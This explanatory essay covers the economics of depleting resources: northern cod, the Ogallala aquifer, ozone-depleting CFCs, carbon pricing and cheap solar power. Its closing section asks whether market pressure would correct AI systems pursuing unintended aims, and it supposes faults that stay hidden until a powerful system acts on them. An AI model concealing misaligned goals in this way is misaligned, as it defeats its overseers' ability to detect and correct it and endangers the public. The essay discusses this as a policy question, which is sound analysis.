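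Northern cod had a spawning stock of 1.6 million tonnes in 1962, and thirty years later only 72,000 to 110,000 tonnes were left. The fisheries minister, John Crosbie, announced a two-year ban on fishing for northern cod in July 1992, and it lasted 32 years. About 40,000 people lost work, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. About 30,000 of them lived in Newfoundland and Labrador, where they made up 12% of the labour force. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Economic Impacts of the Cod Moratorium* reports that the province's population fell by 10% over the next ten years.

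Scientists still disagree about how much of this was due to fishing. Jeffrey Hutchings, who reviewed the competing explanations in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (1996), blamed overfishing alone. But the sea was extremely cold at the time, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that deaths from causes other than fishing rose steeply and peaked in 1992–1994, at a rate that would kill more than 90% of adult cod in a year. Some of those deaths may have been fish that crews caught and threw away, although the model is meant to account for unreported catches. The FRCC's middle position seems right. Natural conditions are sometimes bad for several years in a row, and a stock that loses half its adults to fishing every year has little chance of surviving them.

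### Why good catches hid the decline

The usual way to judge a fish stock from commercial catches assumes that

catch per hour = catchability × size of the stock,

where catchability measures how good boats are at finding and landing fish. If catchability stays the same, a fall in the catch per hour shows that the stock is shrinking. But if better sonar and nets raise catchability by 10% a year, the stock can shrink by 61% in ten years while the catch per hour doesn't change at all.

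Cod also gather in dense patches. In the survey data that Hutchings analysed, the share of research tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76% to 97% between 1981 and 1992. The share that caught more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5% until 1992 and then fell to zero. Cod had disappeared from most of the area, but the few dense patches remained, and a trawler with good electronics could go straight to them. Clark and Mangel had shown in 1979, using tuna as their example, that catch rates may bear little relation to the size of a stock that gathers in this way.

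Government surveys sampled the whole area and showed a smaller stock. The fishing industry objected that scientists were towing their nets where there were no fish. Fishermen in small boats near the shore also reported fewer and smaller cod, but officials relied mainly on data from the offshore trawlers.

Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, recalculated the old estimates using only research surveys. He found that catch rates had inflated the official figures in some years, but he found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. This is a good reason not to treat that assumption as the scientists' main mistake. The high catch rates still mattered, because owners had no financial warning and ministers had a reason to doubt the advice to cut quotas.

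### The fishery since 2024

The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995 and has since recovered to about 542,000 tonnes (uncertainty range 423,000 to 696,000). Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes and raised it to 38,000 in 2025, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. In June 2026 it raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) justifies the increase by saying the stock is in the "healthy zone" for the first time since 1992.

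Part of that improvement comes from scientists lowering their estimate of how large the stock needs to be. The department's assessment warns that the stock's status has improved more than the amount of fish alone would support. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) objects that capelin have still not recovered and that foreign fleets and recreational fishing bring the total catch to more than 65,000 tonnes. The department's assessment gives a 44% chance that, with catches at about that level, the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026.

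A total of 65,000 tonnes is about 12% of the spawning stock, a far lower rate than in the 1980s, so a second collapse does not look likely soon. But the quota more than tripled in two years while the estimated spawning stock grew by 60%, and the stock had barely grown between 2016 and 2024.

### Gordon's open-access model

In 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon had seen a similar pattern on Prince Edward Island, where the number of lobster traps and fishermen kept rising but the catch did not. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". The version of his theory economists now teach adds the biologist Milner Schaefer's equation for the growth of the fish stock.

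Suppose a boat fishing an untouched stock would land 1,000 tonnes a year, and each boat in the fleet eventually reduces every boat's yearly catch by one tonne. Once the stock has adjusted,

catch per boat = 1,000 − number of boats.

Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne. A boat costs $400,000 a year, including wages and a normal return on the owner's money.

| Boats | Price per tonne | Catch per boat (tonnes) | Total catch (tonnes) | Yearly profit of the fleet | Share of the untouched stock left |
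|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $1,000 | 700 | 210,000 | $90 million | 70% |
| 500 | $1,000 | 500 | 250,000 | $50 million | 50% |
| 600 | $1,000 | 400 | 240,000 | 0 | 40% |
| 800 | $2,000 | 200 | 160,000 | 0 | 20% |

A single owner of the whole fishery would use 300 boats, because that fleet earns the most. Under open access, anyone can join. The owner of the 301st boat lands 699 tonnes and makes $299,000, but his boat reduces the catch of each of the other 300 by a tonne. That lost catch is worth $300,000 altogether, so the fleet is $1,000 worse off. He ignores the loss because other people bear it. New boats keep arriving for the same reason until there are 600, each of which just covers its costs. The fleet then no longer earns the scarcity rent, which was $90 million a year with 300 boats.

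The fleet stops growing when a boat only breaks even, which gives

share of the stock left = yearly cost of a boat ÷ (price × catch per boat from an untouched stock).

In this example, the share of the stock left is $400,000 ÷ ($1,000 × 1,000), or 40%. If the price doubles, boats can cover their costs on half the catch, so the fleet grows to 800 boats and only 20% of the stock is left. People then pay twice as much per tonne and eventually get a third less fish, whereas a higher copper price would have increased the supply of copper.

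Better equipment has the same effect on the stock. If sonar doubles what a boat can catch from a given stock at no extra cost, again only 20% is left. A subsidy that halves the cost of a boat would do the same. A mine owner who invents a cheaper method keeps the gain for as long as the ore lasts, but in an open fishery the gain attracts more fishing until nobody makes a profit.

In the model, fish get harder to catch as they become scarce, so crews stop fishing before the last one is gone. This effect was weak for northern cod, because trawlers could still fill their nets from the remaining patches of fish.

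Gordon's model fits the years before 1977 best, when foreign fleets could fish almost anywhere on the Grand Banks. Afterwards Canada controlled most of the stock and could have protected it. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000) therefore blames politics for the collapse and argues that it was avoidable. But the economic pressure Gordon described remained. Each boat still gained by catching its fish before the others reached the quota, and fishermen in an oversized fleet had good reason to lobby for a higher quota. Outside the 200-mile limit, boats from the European Union caught five times their international quota of cod, flounder and redfish between 1986 and 1991.

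### Would an owner have saved the fish?

Gordon's model suggests that a single owner would conserve the stock, but Colin Clark, a Canadian mathematician, showed in 1973 that this is not always true. An owner can compare the fish with money in the bank, as Hotelling's mine owner does with ore. Suppose a stock is worth $100 million and grows by 2% a year, and the interest rate is 5%. The owner would earn $2 million a year by catching only the growth, but $5 million a year by catching everything and banking the money.

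He might still wait if he expected the price of fish to rise by 3% a year, since the growth of the stock and the rising price together would match the interest. Slow-breeding fish are therefore worth leaving in the water only if their price rises almost as fast as Hotelling's rule requires for ore.

Clark's result holds only if the interest rate is well above the fastest rate at which the animals can multiply and it is profitable to catch the last of them. Whales, which Clark had in mind, come close to meeting the first condition, but cod breed much faster. If the FRCC was right that boats could safely take somewhat less than 20% of the larger cod each year, a healthy stock would have earned its owner a far higher return than a bank account, and he would probably have kept the stock.

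### When rarity raises the price

In the standard model, the rising cost of finding the last animals protects them. *Rarity Value and Species Extinction* (Franck Courchamp and colleagues, 2006) pointed out that this protection fails if people value a species more because it is rare. In the example above, a boat lands 400 tonnes when 40% of the stock is left and sells them for $400,000. When 4% is left, it lands 40 tonnes. If rarity has raised the price tenfold, the boat still earns $400,000 and keeps fishing. If the price rises faster than the catch falls, hunting becomes more profitable as the animals disappear.

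Their examples included trophies, exotic pets and luxury foods. The Chinese bahaba is a large fish whose swim bladder is sold as a medicine and costs more than gold by weight. Boats kept searching for it after catches had fallen by about 99%. In a later experiment, Gault, Meinard and Courchamp (2008) offered people two identical samples of caviar, one labelled as coming from a rarer sturgeon, and most people preferred that one.

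This feedback makes scarcity worse, but it probably applies to few species. Most people who buy cod want an inexpensive white fish, and after 1992 they could buy pollock or haddock instead. Substitution relieved the shortage for these buyers, much as aluminium did for users of copper, but it came too late to help the cod. Too many boats and a misjudged quota had caused the fish to disappear before buyers had any reason to switch.

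### Pumping the Ogallala aquifer

The Ogallala aquifer, which lies under eight states from South Dakota to Texas, has a similar problem. Farmers began pumping from it on a large scale around 1950. The US Geological Survey estimates that by 2015 its water level had fallen about 16 feet on average, with a drop of more than 40 feet in Texas but less than one foot in Nebraska, where rain and rivers replace much more of what farmers take. The drier southern part would take centuries or longer to refill.

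A farmer pays for the well, the pump and the energy, but not for the water itself, the higher pumping costs he causes his neighbours, or the crops that people will be unable to irrigate later. Raising an acre-foot of water, enough to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, takes roughly 1.7 kilowatt-hours for each foot of lift. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the energy to raise an acre-foot from 200 feet down costs $34. If the water level drops by a foot, the next acre-foot costs 17 cents more, which is too little to change what anyone plants. If the farmer saves water, some of it flows towards his neighbours' wells.

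Economists disagree about how much this costs. Micha Gisser and David Sánchez (1980) calculated that in the Pecos basin in New Mexico, the best possible plan would earn farmers hardly more than uncontrolled pumping, because farmers eventually pump less anyway as the water gets deeper. That is plausible for a very large aquifer with many years of water left. It applies poorly to the parts of western Kansas and Texas where wells are already failing, because a farmer there who pumps less today may be able to irrigate for years longer.

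In one such area, mostly in Sheridan County in north-west Kansas, farmers proposed a limit on their own water use. Since 2013 the state has enforced an allowance, initially 55 inches of water per acre over five years, which was about a fifth less than they had been using. Krystal Drysdale and Nathan Hendricks (2018) compared these farms with others just outside the boundary and found that the limit reduced pumping by 26%. Most farmers grew the same crops with less water, and monitoring by Kansas State University suggested that their profits held up. The water level is still falling, but more slowly. Farmers could evidently have saved water at little cost for years, but pumping had not been expensive enough to make them look for ways to do it.

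### Catch shares and community rules

Many economists conclude from such cases that property rights are the remedy. Karpoff (2021) traces the commons problem to rights of use that do not exclude other people. The usual proposal for fisheries is a catch share, in which the government sets a total catch and gives each holder a fixed percentage of it, which the holder can normally sell. A boat owner with 1% of the quota no longer has to race the others. If the stock recovers and the quota doubles, the owner's share is worth more, so the owner gains from restraint today. In the example above, 1% of the $90 million profit is $900,000 a year, which is worth $18 million at 5% interest.

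Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, examined 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its yearly catch was below 10% of its record catch. The 121 fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed by 2003 as the rest. They estimated that if every fishery had adopted catch shares from 1970, 9% would have collapsed by 2003 instead of 27%.

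The comparison may overstate the benefit of catch shares. Governments introduced them mainly in countries such as New Zealand and Iceland, which also have good scientists and strict enforcement. Costello and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing similar fisheries, but could not measure the quality of management directly. A low catch is also an imperfect sign of a small stock, because a government may have cut the quota to let the fish recover.

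Later tests support part of the claim. Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith (2017) compared American fisheries before and after they adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that did not, and found that boats spread their fishing over a longer season. This is good evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish. Michael Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) compared 345 fish stocks under different kinds of management, and found that catch shares kept fishing closer to its targets but that the stocks were not clearly larger. Catch shares seem to help a government enforce a sensible limit, and most of the conservation seems to come from the limit.

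Canada gave its offshore companies individual shares of the northern cod quota in the early 1980s, but the stock still collapsed because the total quota was too high. The Fisheries Resource Conservation Council found that individual quotas in the Atlantic fisheries had reduced fleet capacity only slightly. The quotas also encouraged crews to throw back less valuable fish, dead, and fill their quotas with larger ones.

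Private ownership and government control are not the only options. *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, in *Choices*, argues that what Gordon called common property was really the absence of property. S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Richard Bishop had made a similar point in 1975, arguing that communities have long managed shared resources successfully by deciding who may use them and how.

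The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom gathered the evidence for this in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared pasture than they could feed through the winter. Fishermen at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots, then moved to the next spot each day so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Near Los Angeles, heavy pumping was drawing seawater into wells, so the water users negotiated limits and had courts enforce them. Arrangements that lasted usually had clear boundaries and rules that the users had helped to make. The users also watched each other, and punished first offences lightly and repeated ones more severely.

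Ostrom's cases show that private ownership isn't necessary for conservation, but they can't show how often communities succeed, because she chose many of them for having lasted. She also described several failures. Her conditions are easiest to meet where fairly few people use a resource that stays in one place, as in Sheridan County.

Fishermen at Petty Harbour, a village near St John's, set up a protected zone in their own waters, formed a cooperative in 1983 and asked the government to lower the cod quotas. They could restrain each other, but cod move around, and the fishermen had no authority over the trawlers catching the same cod offshore.

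## The ozone layer and the climate, where damage had no price

Cod and irrigated crops had buyers, though their prices did little to protect the fish or the water. Nobody buys the ozone layer or a stable climate, so governments had to create the incentive to protect them. They did so for the ozone layer within about fifteen years of the first warning, but have only partly done so for the climate, and carbon dioxide emissions were still rising in 2025.

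### Krutilla's asymmetry

John Krutilla, an economist at Resources for the Future, explained in *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967) why this kind of scarcity would get worse. He wrote that saving stocks of materials for later generations "may now be outmoded by advances in technology" (reprinted in Banzhaf 2017). The harder task was to preserve unspoiled natural environments, because industry can replace copper with aluminium but cannot reproduce the Grand Canyon. Smith (1975) made the same distinction in *Relative Prices, Technical Change, and Environmental Preservation*. Better technology helps people produce more manufactured goods, but not more of what nature provides. As people get richer they want more of both, so natural environments become more valuable relative to manufactured goods.

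This matters for decisions that nobody can undo. Suppose a dam would earn $10 million in its first year, but its advantage over other power stations shrinks by 2% a year as they improve. The canyon it would flood is worth $3 million to visitors in the first year, and that value grows by 3% a year. At 5% interest, the dam is worth $10 million ÷ (0.05 + 0.02), or $143 million, and the canyon is worth $3 million ÷ (0.05 − 0.03), or $150 million, even though the dam would earn more in each of the first 24 years. *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, 1972) extended Krutilla's argument to such choices.

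Krutilla was thinking mainly of wilderness. Krautkraemer applies the argument to the climate, clean air, fresh water and the places where people put their waste. Many of these are open-access resources, and many are also public goods, so a person who pays to protect them protects everyone else too. He adds that some of the harm from using ecosystems is impossible to identify in advance because they are so interconnected, and that even a government that wanted to price this harm would therefore not know what to charge.

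The asymmetry isn't absolute. Sunscreen replaces some of what the ozone layer does for people, though it does nothing for crops or plankton.

### From the 1974 warning to the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and is then free to react with another, so one atom can destroy many thousands. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer, and the price of products such as spray deodorant did not include this harm.

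Many Americans stopped buying aerosols anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most sprays, which had accounted for about half of the country's CFC use. The switch was easy because butane and similar gases were already on sale and cost less. Refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and electronics cleaning had no such replacement. Those uses kept growing, and by 1986 world output of the main CFCs was almost back to its 1974 peak.

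In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. The lowest reading fell from 194 Dobson units (a measure of the ozone overhead) in 1979 to 124 in 1985, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum*. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole. The first version required rich countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the 1990s. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 replaced that target with a ban from 1996.

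The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help them pay for the change. The fund still operates, and in November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, about half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### The American tax and permits

The United States gave CFC producers and importers permits based on their 1986 output and imports, and let them trade the permits. A limit on supply raises the price, and the permit holder keeps the difference between that price and the cost of production. The law created something like the scarcity rent of a mine, and officials expected a handful of chemical companies to earn billions of dollars from it. Congress responded with a tax on the most common CFCs, which had cost less than a dollar a pound.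 The tax was $1.37 a pound from 1990 and had reached $5.35 by 1995.

Companies that used CFCs now had an incentive to replace them, which no market had given them. The telephone equipment maker Northern Telecom found it could stop using CFCs to clean its circuit boards, and reported spending about $1 million on the change and saving $4 million. AT&T helped develop a cleaning fluid made partly from orange peel. For refrigerators and car air conditioners, chemical companies began selling HFC-134a, a gas without chlorine, at the end of 1990. Chemists had known about the compound for decades, but nobody had built a factory to make it because it cost several times as much as a CFC.

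A cheap substitute for CFCs in sprays came before the law, but for most other uses the law came before the substitutes. Eugenie Dugoua, in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted patents and scientific articles that mention CFC substitutes and compared them with those on other air pollutants. Research on the substitutes grew strongly after the treaty, which is good evidence against the common claim that governments could agree only because the replacements were ready.

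### DuPont's commercial interest

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised to stop if credible evidence showed they were harmful, and it started looking for substitutes, but it largely gave up the search around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if customers had a reason to pay for them, and it came out in favour of an international limit.

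*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont supported the limit because it expected to profit. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and were a cheap product that many companies could make. The substitutes would be expensive, and DuPont was better placed than most competitors to develop them. Some European officials suspected at the time that the American position was a plan to help American companies.

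The dates make it hard to believe that DuPont was behind the regulation. Early in March 1988, six months after the treaty, its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify a dramatic cut in emissions. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs only later that month, after a panel of scientists had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. Commercial interest probably explains why DuPont, the largest producer, stopped opposing limits once it expected them, and why the ban came faster than the treaty first required. But DuPont would have had no market for an expensive substitute without the threat of a law.

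### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but CFCs stay in the air for decades. If current policies remain in place, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

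One year's ozone loss is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) reports that the loss over Antarctica peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over the continent, produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years. NOAA (2026) still expects recovery later this century, and quotes an estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

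The treaty also exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories turn into other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. But Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6%, and this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Eos' *Repairing the Ozone Layer May Take Longer Than Expected* notes that part of the increase comes from making the gases that replaced CFCs.

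Reimann and colleagues expect the leaks, if they continue, to delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The date when ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine were forecast to return to their old level had already slipped from 2049 to 2066, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. A further seven-year delay would move it to 2073.

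HFCs, the main replacements in cooling, spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to reduce them only in 2016, in the Kigali Amendment to the same treaty. Until then, the law put a price on damage to the ozone layer but not on the warming that HFCs caused.

### Why plentiful fuel makes the climate problem worse

Fossil fuels will not run out soon enough for their rising price to protect the climate. Burning the world's oil reserves of 1.7 trillion barrels, at 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide a barrel, would release about 730 billion tonnes, and burning its coal reserves would release more than 2,000 billion. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of researchers, estimated in late 2025 that people could emit about 170 billion tonnes more and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, or about 1,055 billion for 2°C.

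Reserve growth, better recovery and fracturing relieved the shortage of oil but made climate change worse, because they kept fuel cheaper than it would otherwise have been and people burned more of it. Shale gas is a partial exception, since in American power stations it replaced coal, which emits about twice as much carbon dioxide.

The missing part of the price is large. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. At that rate, burning a barrel of oil does about $80 of damage, which is more than the average price of a barrel in 2025. Other estimates range from a few tens of dollars a tonne to well over a thousand, largely because economists disagree about how much weight to give people who will live centuries from now.

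In Hotelling's theory, owners who look ahead save ore for the future, but the same foresight can harm the climate. An owner who expects a high carbon tax in twenty years has a reason to sell more oil now. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the green paradox. It is a stronger argument against announcing a tax long before charging it than against a tax that starts at once.

### Research that follows the larger sector

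Solar electricity can replace electricity from coal, so research on energy supply tends to favour whichever source is already ahead. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous (2012) worked out what this means for climate policy in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous explain the model step by step.

A fixed number of scientists choose each year between improving clean machines and improving dirty ones, and they go where they expect more profit. If dirty technology is ahead, the price effect favours clean research. But dirty energy has the larger market, and a scientist who works on it starts from better machines. When the two kinds of energy are good substitutes, these advantages outweigh the price effect. If research is equally difficult in both sectors, and leaving out a small correction for the current year's progress,

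profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (clean technology ÷ dirty technology)^(*σ*−1),

where *σ* = 1 + *β*(*ε* − 1). Here *ε* is the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty energy, and *β* is labour's share of the cost of producing each. Most of the estimates that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite put *ε* between 2 and 3, and higher in electricity. With *ε* = 2.5 and *β* = 2/3, *σ* is 2 and the exponent is 1.

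Suppose clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. Clean research then earns half as much, every scientist works on dirty machines, and the gap grows. Emissions rise without limit. A government can change this with a research subsidy at rate *q* or a carbon tax at rate *τ*, which multiply the left-hand profit ratio by

(1 + *q*) × (1 + *τ*)^*ε*.

A subsidy that doubles the profit from clean research, or a 32% tax on dirty energy, is just enough to make clean research as profitable as dirty research. A slightly higher subsidy or tax moves all the scientists to clean machines. If they improve these machines by 2% a year, clean technology catches up with dirty technology in 35 years. The policy can then end, because clean research is more profitable even without it.

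If the government waits 20 years while dirty technology improves by 2% a year, clean technology is then only a third as productive as dirty technology, the tax has to be 55%, and catching up takes 55 years. Economic growth is slow throughout the catch-up because scientists are improving the less productive technology. Starting early is therefore much cheaper in this model. Earlier economists, who assumed that technology improves on its own, had usually recommended a low carbon tax that rises gradually.

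The best policy subsidizes clean research as well as taxing carbon. An inventor who improves a solar panel helps everyone who later improves it further, but earns nothing from those later improvements. The same is true of a gas turbine, but if clean energy is going to take over, fewer people will build on the turbine. The market therefore undervalues clean research more than research on fossil fuels. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous point out that the case for the subsidy depends on how the model treats invention, and that in some other models a carbon tax is enough.

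The lock-in depends on the assumption that clean inventors learn nothing from dirty technology. If they can borrow a lot from it, the gap does not keep growing on its own. Evidence from car makers suggests the lock-in is real but incomplete. In Aghion and colleagues' comparison of companies facing different fuel prices, those with many combustion-engine patents tended to keep patenting combustion engines. But 10% higher fuel prices were also associated with about 10% more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars.

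### Who paid for cheap solar panels?

Solar modules cost more than $100 a watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and Chinese factories sold them for about 10 cents in 2025. Lithium-ion battery packs cost $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to BloombergNEF, more than 90% less than in 2010. For solar modules, the cost has fallen by roughly 20% with each doubling of the total ever produced:

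cost = starting cost × 0.8^(number of doublings).

World solar capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to more than 2,000 in 2024. That is 11 doublings, which by this formula should cut the cost by 91%. But the formula cannot show that production caused the fall in cost, because people also buy more panels when panels get cheaper for other reasons.

*Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules* (Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik, 2018) estimates how much silicon prices, wafer thickness, factory size and other factors contributed to a 97% fall in the cost of solar modules between 1980 and 2012. Research mattered most until about 2001, and larger factories became more important afterwards. What workers learned by making panels accounted for only a small part of the fall. The paper attributes about 60% of it to policies that enlarged the market, because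 companies would not otherwise have built the factories or paid for much of the research.

The most important of these policies was probably a German law of 2000. It guaranteed owners of solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, when households were paying about 14 cents for electricity. German consumers covered the difference on their bills. Chinese companies bought equipment from Europe and the United States, built factories to supply this market and competed fiercely on price. Local governments in China provided cheap land and loans. The most recent price falls overstate the progress, since several of the largest Chinese makers were selling at a loss in 2024 and 2025.

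Lithium-ion batteries, by contrast, began in consumer electronics. Sony first sold them in 1991 for video cameras, and buyers of phones and laptops paid for the next two decades of improvement. Subsidies and sales rules for electric cars became important only later. Micah Ziegler, Juhyun Song and Jessika Trancik (2021) attributed more than half of the fall in the batteries' cost to research, mostly in chemistry and materials.

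Solar power fits the 2012 model well. A few governments paid for a technology that was far behind, and in many countries it is now the cheapest new source of electricity, even without subsidies. Carbon prices helped very little, though. The model also assumes that clean energy remains an equally good substitute as it grows, but solar panels need batteries to replace coal at night.

### Emissions and carbon prices in 2025 and 2026

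Emissions are still rising despite the fall in costs. The Global Carbon Project estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by 1.1% in 2025, to a record 38.1 billion tonnes. The world was about 1.44°C warmer in 2025 than in 1850–1900, compared with about 1.55°C warmer in 2024. Solar power supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and demand for energy kept growing.

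The World Bank counted 80 carbon taxes and trading systems in 2025, covering about 28% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of roughly $19 a tonne. Averaged over all emissions, the price is about $5 a tonne, compared with the American estimate of $190 in damage per tonne.

Where governments do charge for carbon, companies respond. Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies of 21 carbon-pricing schemes and found that most had reduced emissions, typically by 5% to 21%. Britain added its own charge to the European carbon price in 2013. Coal provided about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, and the country's last coal-fired power station closed in 2024. The effect on invention is less clear. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) found that the European trading system increased low-carbon patents by up to 10% among the companies it covered,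 but these companies file so few low-carbon patents that the European total rose by only about 1%.

An optimist can conclude that the mechanism works once somebody pays, so climate policy only needs to supply the payment. A pessimist can reply that getting somebody to pay is the only hard part. In April 2025 Canada abolished its consumer carbon charge, and later that year the European Union postponed a new carbon price on petrol and heating fuel from 2027 to 2028.

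Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compared the two treaties by what the United States stood to gain. American officials had estimated that phasing out CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. A country that suffers a tenth of the world's damage from carbon dioxide gains only $19 by preventing $190 of harm, but pays the whole cost of preventing it. And while a few dozen companies made CFCs, almost every household and industry burns fossil fuel.

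The pessimist seems closer to the truth about carbon prices, but cheap solar panels have reduced the difficulty. Germany began supporting solar power without an international agreement, and a government can now cut emissions at a much lower cost than in 2000. The European Union has also borrowed the Montreal Protocol's use of trade pressure. Since January 2026 its carbon charge has applied to imported steel, cement and several other goods, unless the exporting country already charges for the carbon, so foreign governments have a reason to collect the money themselves.

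### Damage that outlasts the delay

When damage is permanent and its size uncertain, waiting can be better than acting now. Suppose draining a marsh is worth $10 million, and the marsh left alone will turn out to be worth either $4 million or $14 million, with equal chances. Draining it now is worth more than the $9 million average from never draining it. But suppose scientists will know the marsh's value in a few years, and waiting until then reduces the value of draining to $9 million. If the owner waits, half the time he drains the marsh and gets $9 million, and half the time he keeps it and has $14 million. That averages $11.5 million, which beats the $10 million from draining now. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher proved the general point in 1974.

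With emissions, the damage continues while governments wait, and a substantial part of today's carbon dioxide will still be in the air in a thousand years. Robert Pindyck and others have pointed out that climate policy is hard to reverse too, since nobody gets back the money spent on a wind farm that turns out to be unnecessary. That commitment is much shorter, though, because a wind farm lasts about 25 years.

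Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air could in principle act as a backstop technology and cap the cost of waiting. Removal now costs at least several hundred dollars per tonne. At $500 per tonne, removing the world's 2025 fossil-fuel emissions would cost $19 trillion, about a sixth of a year's world output. It would not bring back an extinct species, nor would it restore a melted ice sheet for many centuries.

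## Whether markets would correct misaligned AI

Buyers pay more for copper when it gets scarcer, but they do not pay more for an AI system when it becomes more likely to pursue aims that nobody intended. Misaligned AI could trigger a correction only if the danger cost developers money in another way, through lost customers, lawsuits, higher insurance premiums or lower share prices. Such costs push companies to fix faults that people notice, but they protect much less against a fault that stays hidden until a powerful system acts on it, or against a disaster after which nobody could sue.

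### The comparison with failed forecasts

Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Paul Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. It attributes the failure of Ehrlich's predictions to human inventiveness, which let farm output grow faster than population, but it identifies nothing similar that would reduce the risk from AI. It argues instead that chess, Yudkowsky's favourite example, is far simpler than the real world, that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, and that nobody was close to building superhuman AI. These are reasons to think the danger is small or distant, but they don't show that a growing danger would lead people to reduce it. The last objection is also weaker now, because AI systems have become far more capable since 2023.

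James Lewis makes a broader version of the comparison in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, an American research institute. He calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that proved wrong, including the population bomb and peak oil. His one exception is nuclear war, a risk he says fell when countries dismantled weapons. Governments did this without a market paying them to.

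Neither article identifies a mechanism, so the argument depends on the record of past warnings, which is less reassuring than it looks. Some warnings come to nothing because people act on them, as governments did after the 1974 warning about CFCs. Others were right, including those from scientists who wanted lower cod quotas. No list of past warnings could include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. Suppose 20 independent warnings of extinction each had a 1% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 would fail is 82%, so 20 failures are only weak evidence that the risk was zero rather than 1%.

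### Why companies might make AI safer anyway

A better argument for a market response is that developers can charge more for AI systems that follow instructions, because a company that uses AI to write software or answer its phones loses money if the system doesn't follow them. Some alignment research is therefore part of ordinary product development.

Visible failures can also cost companies money. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023, after its chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, which announced parental controls about a week later.

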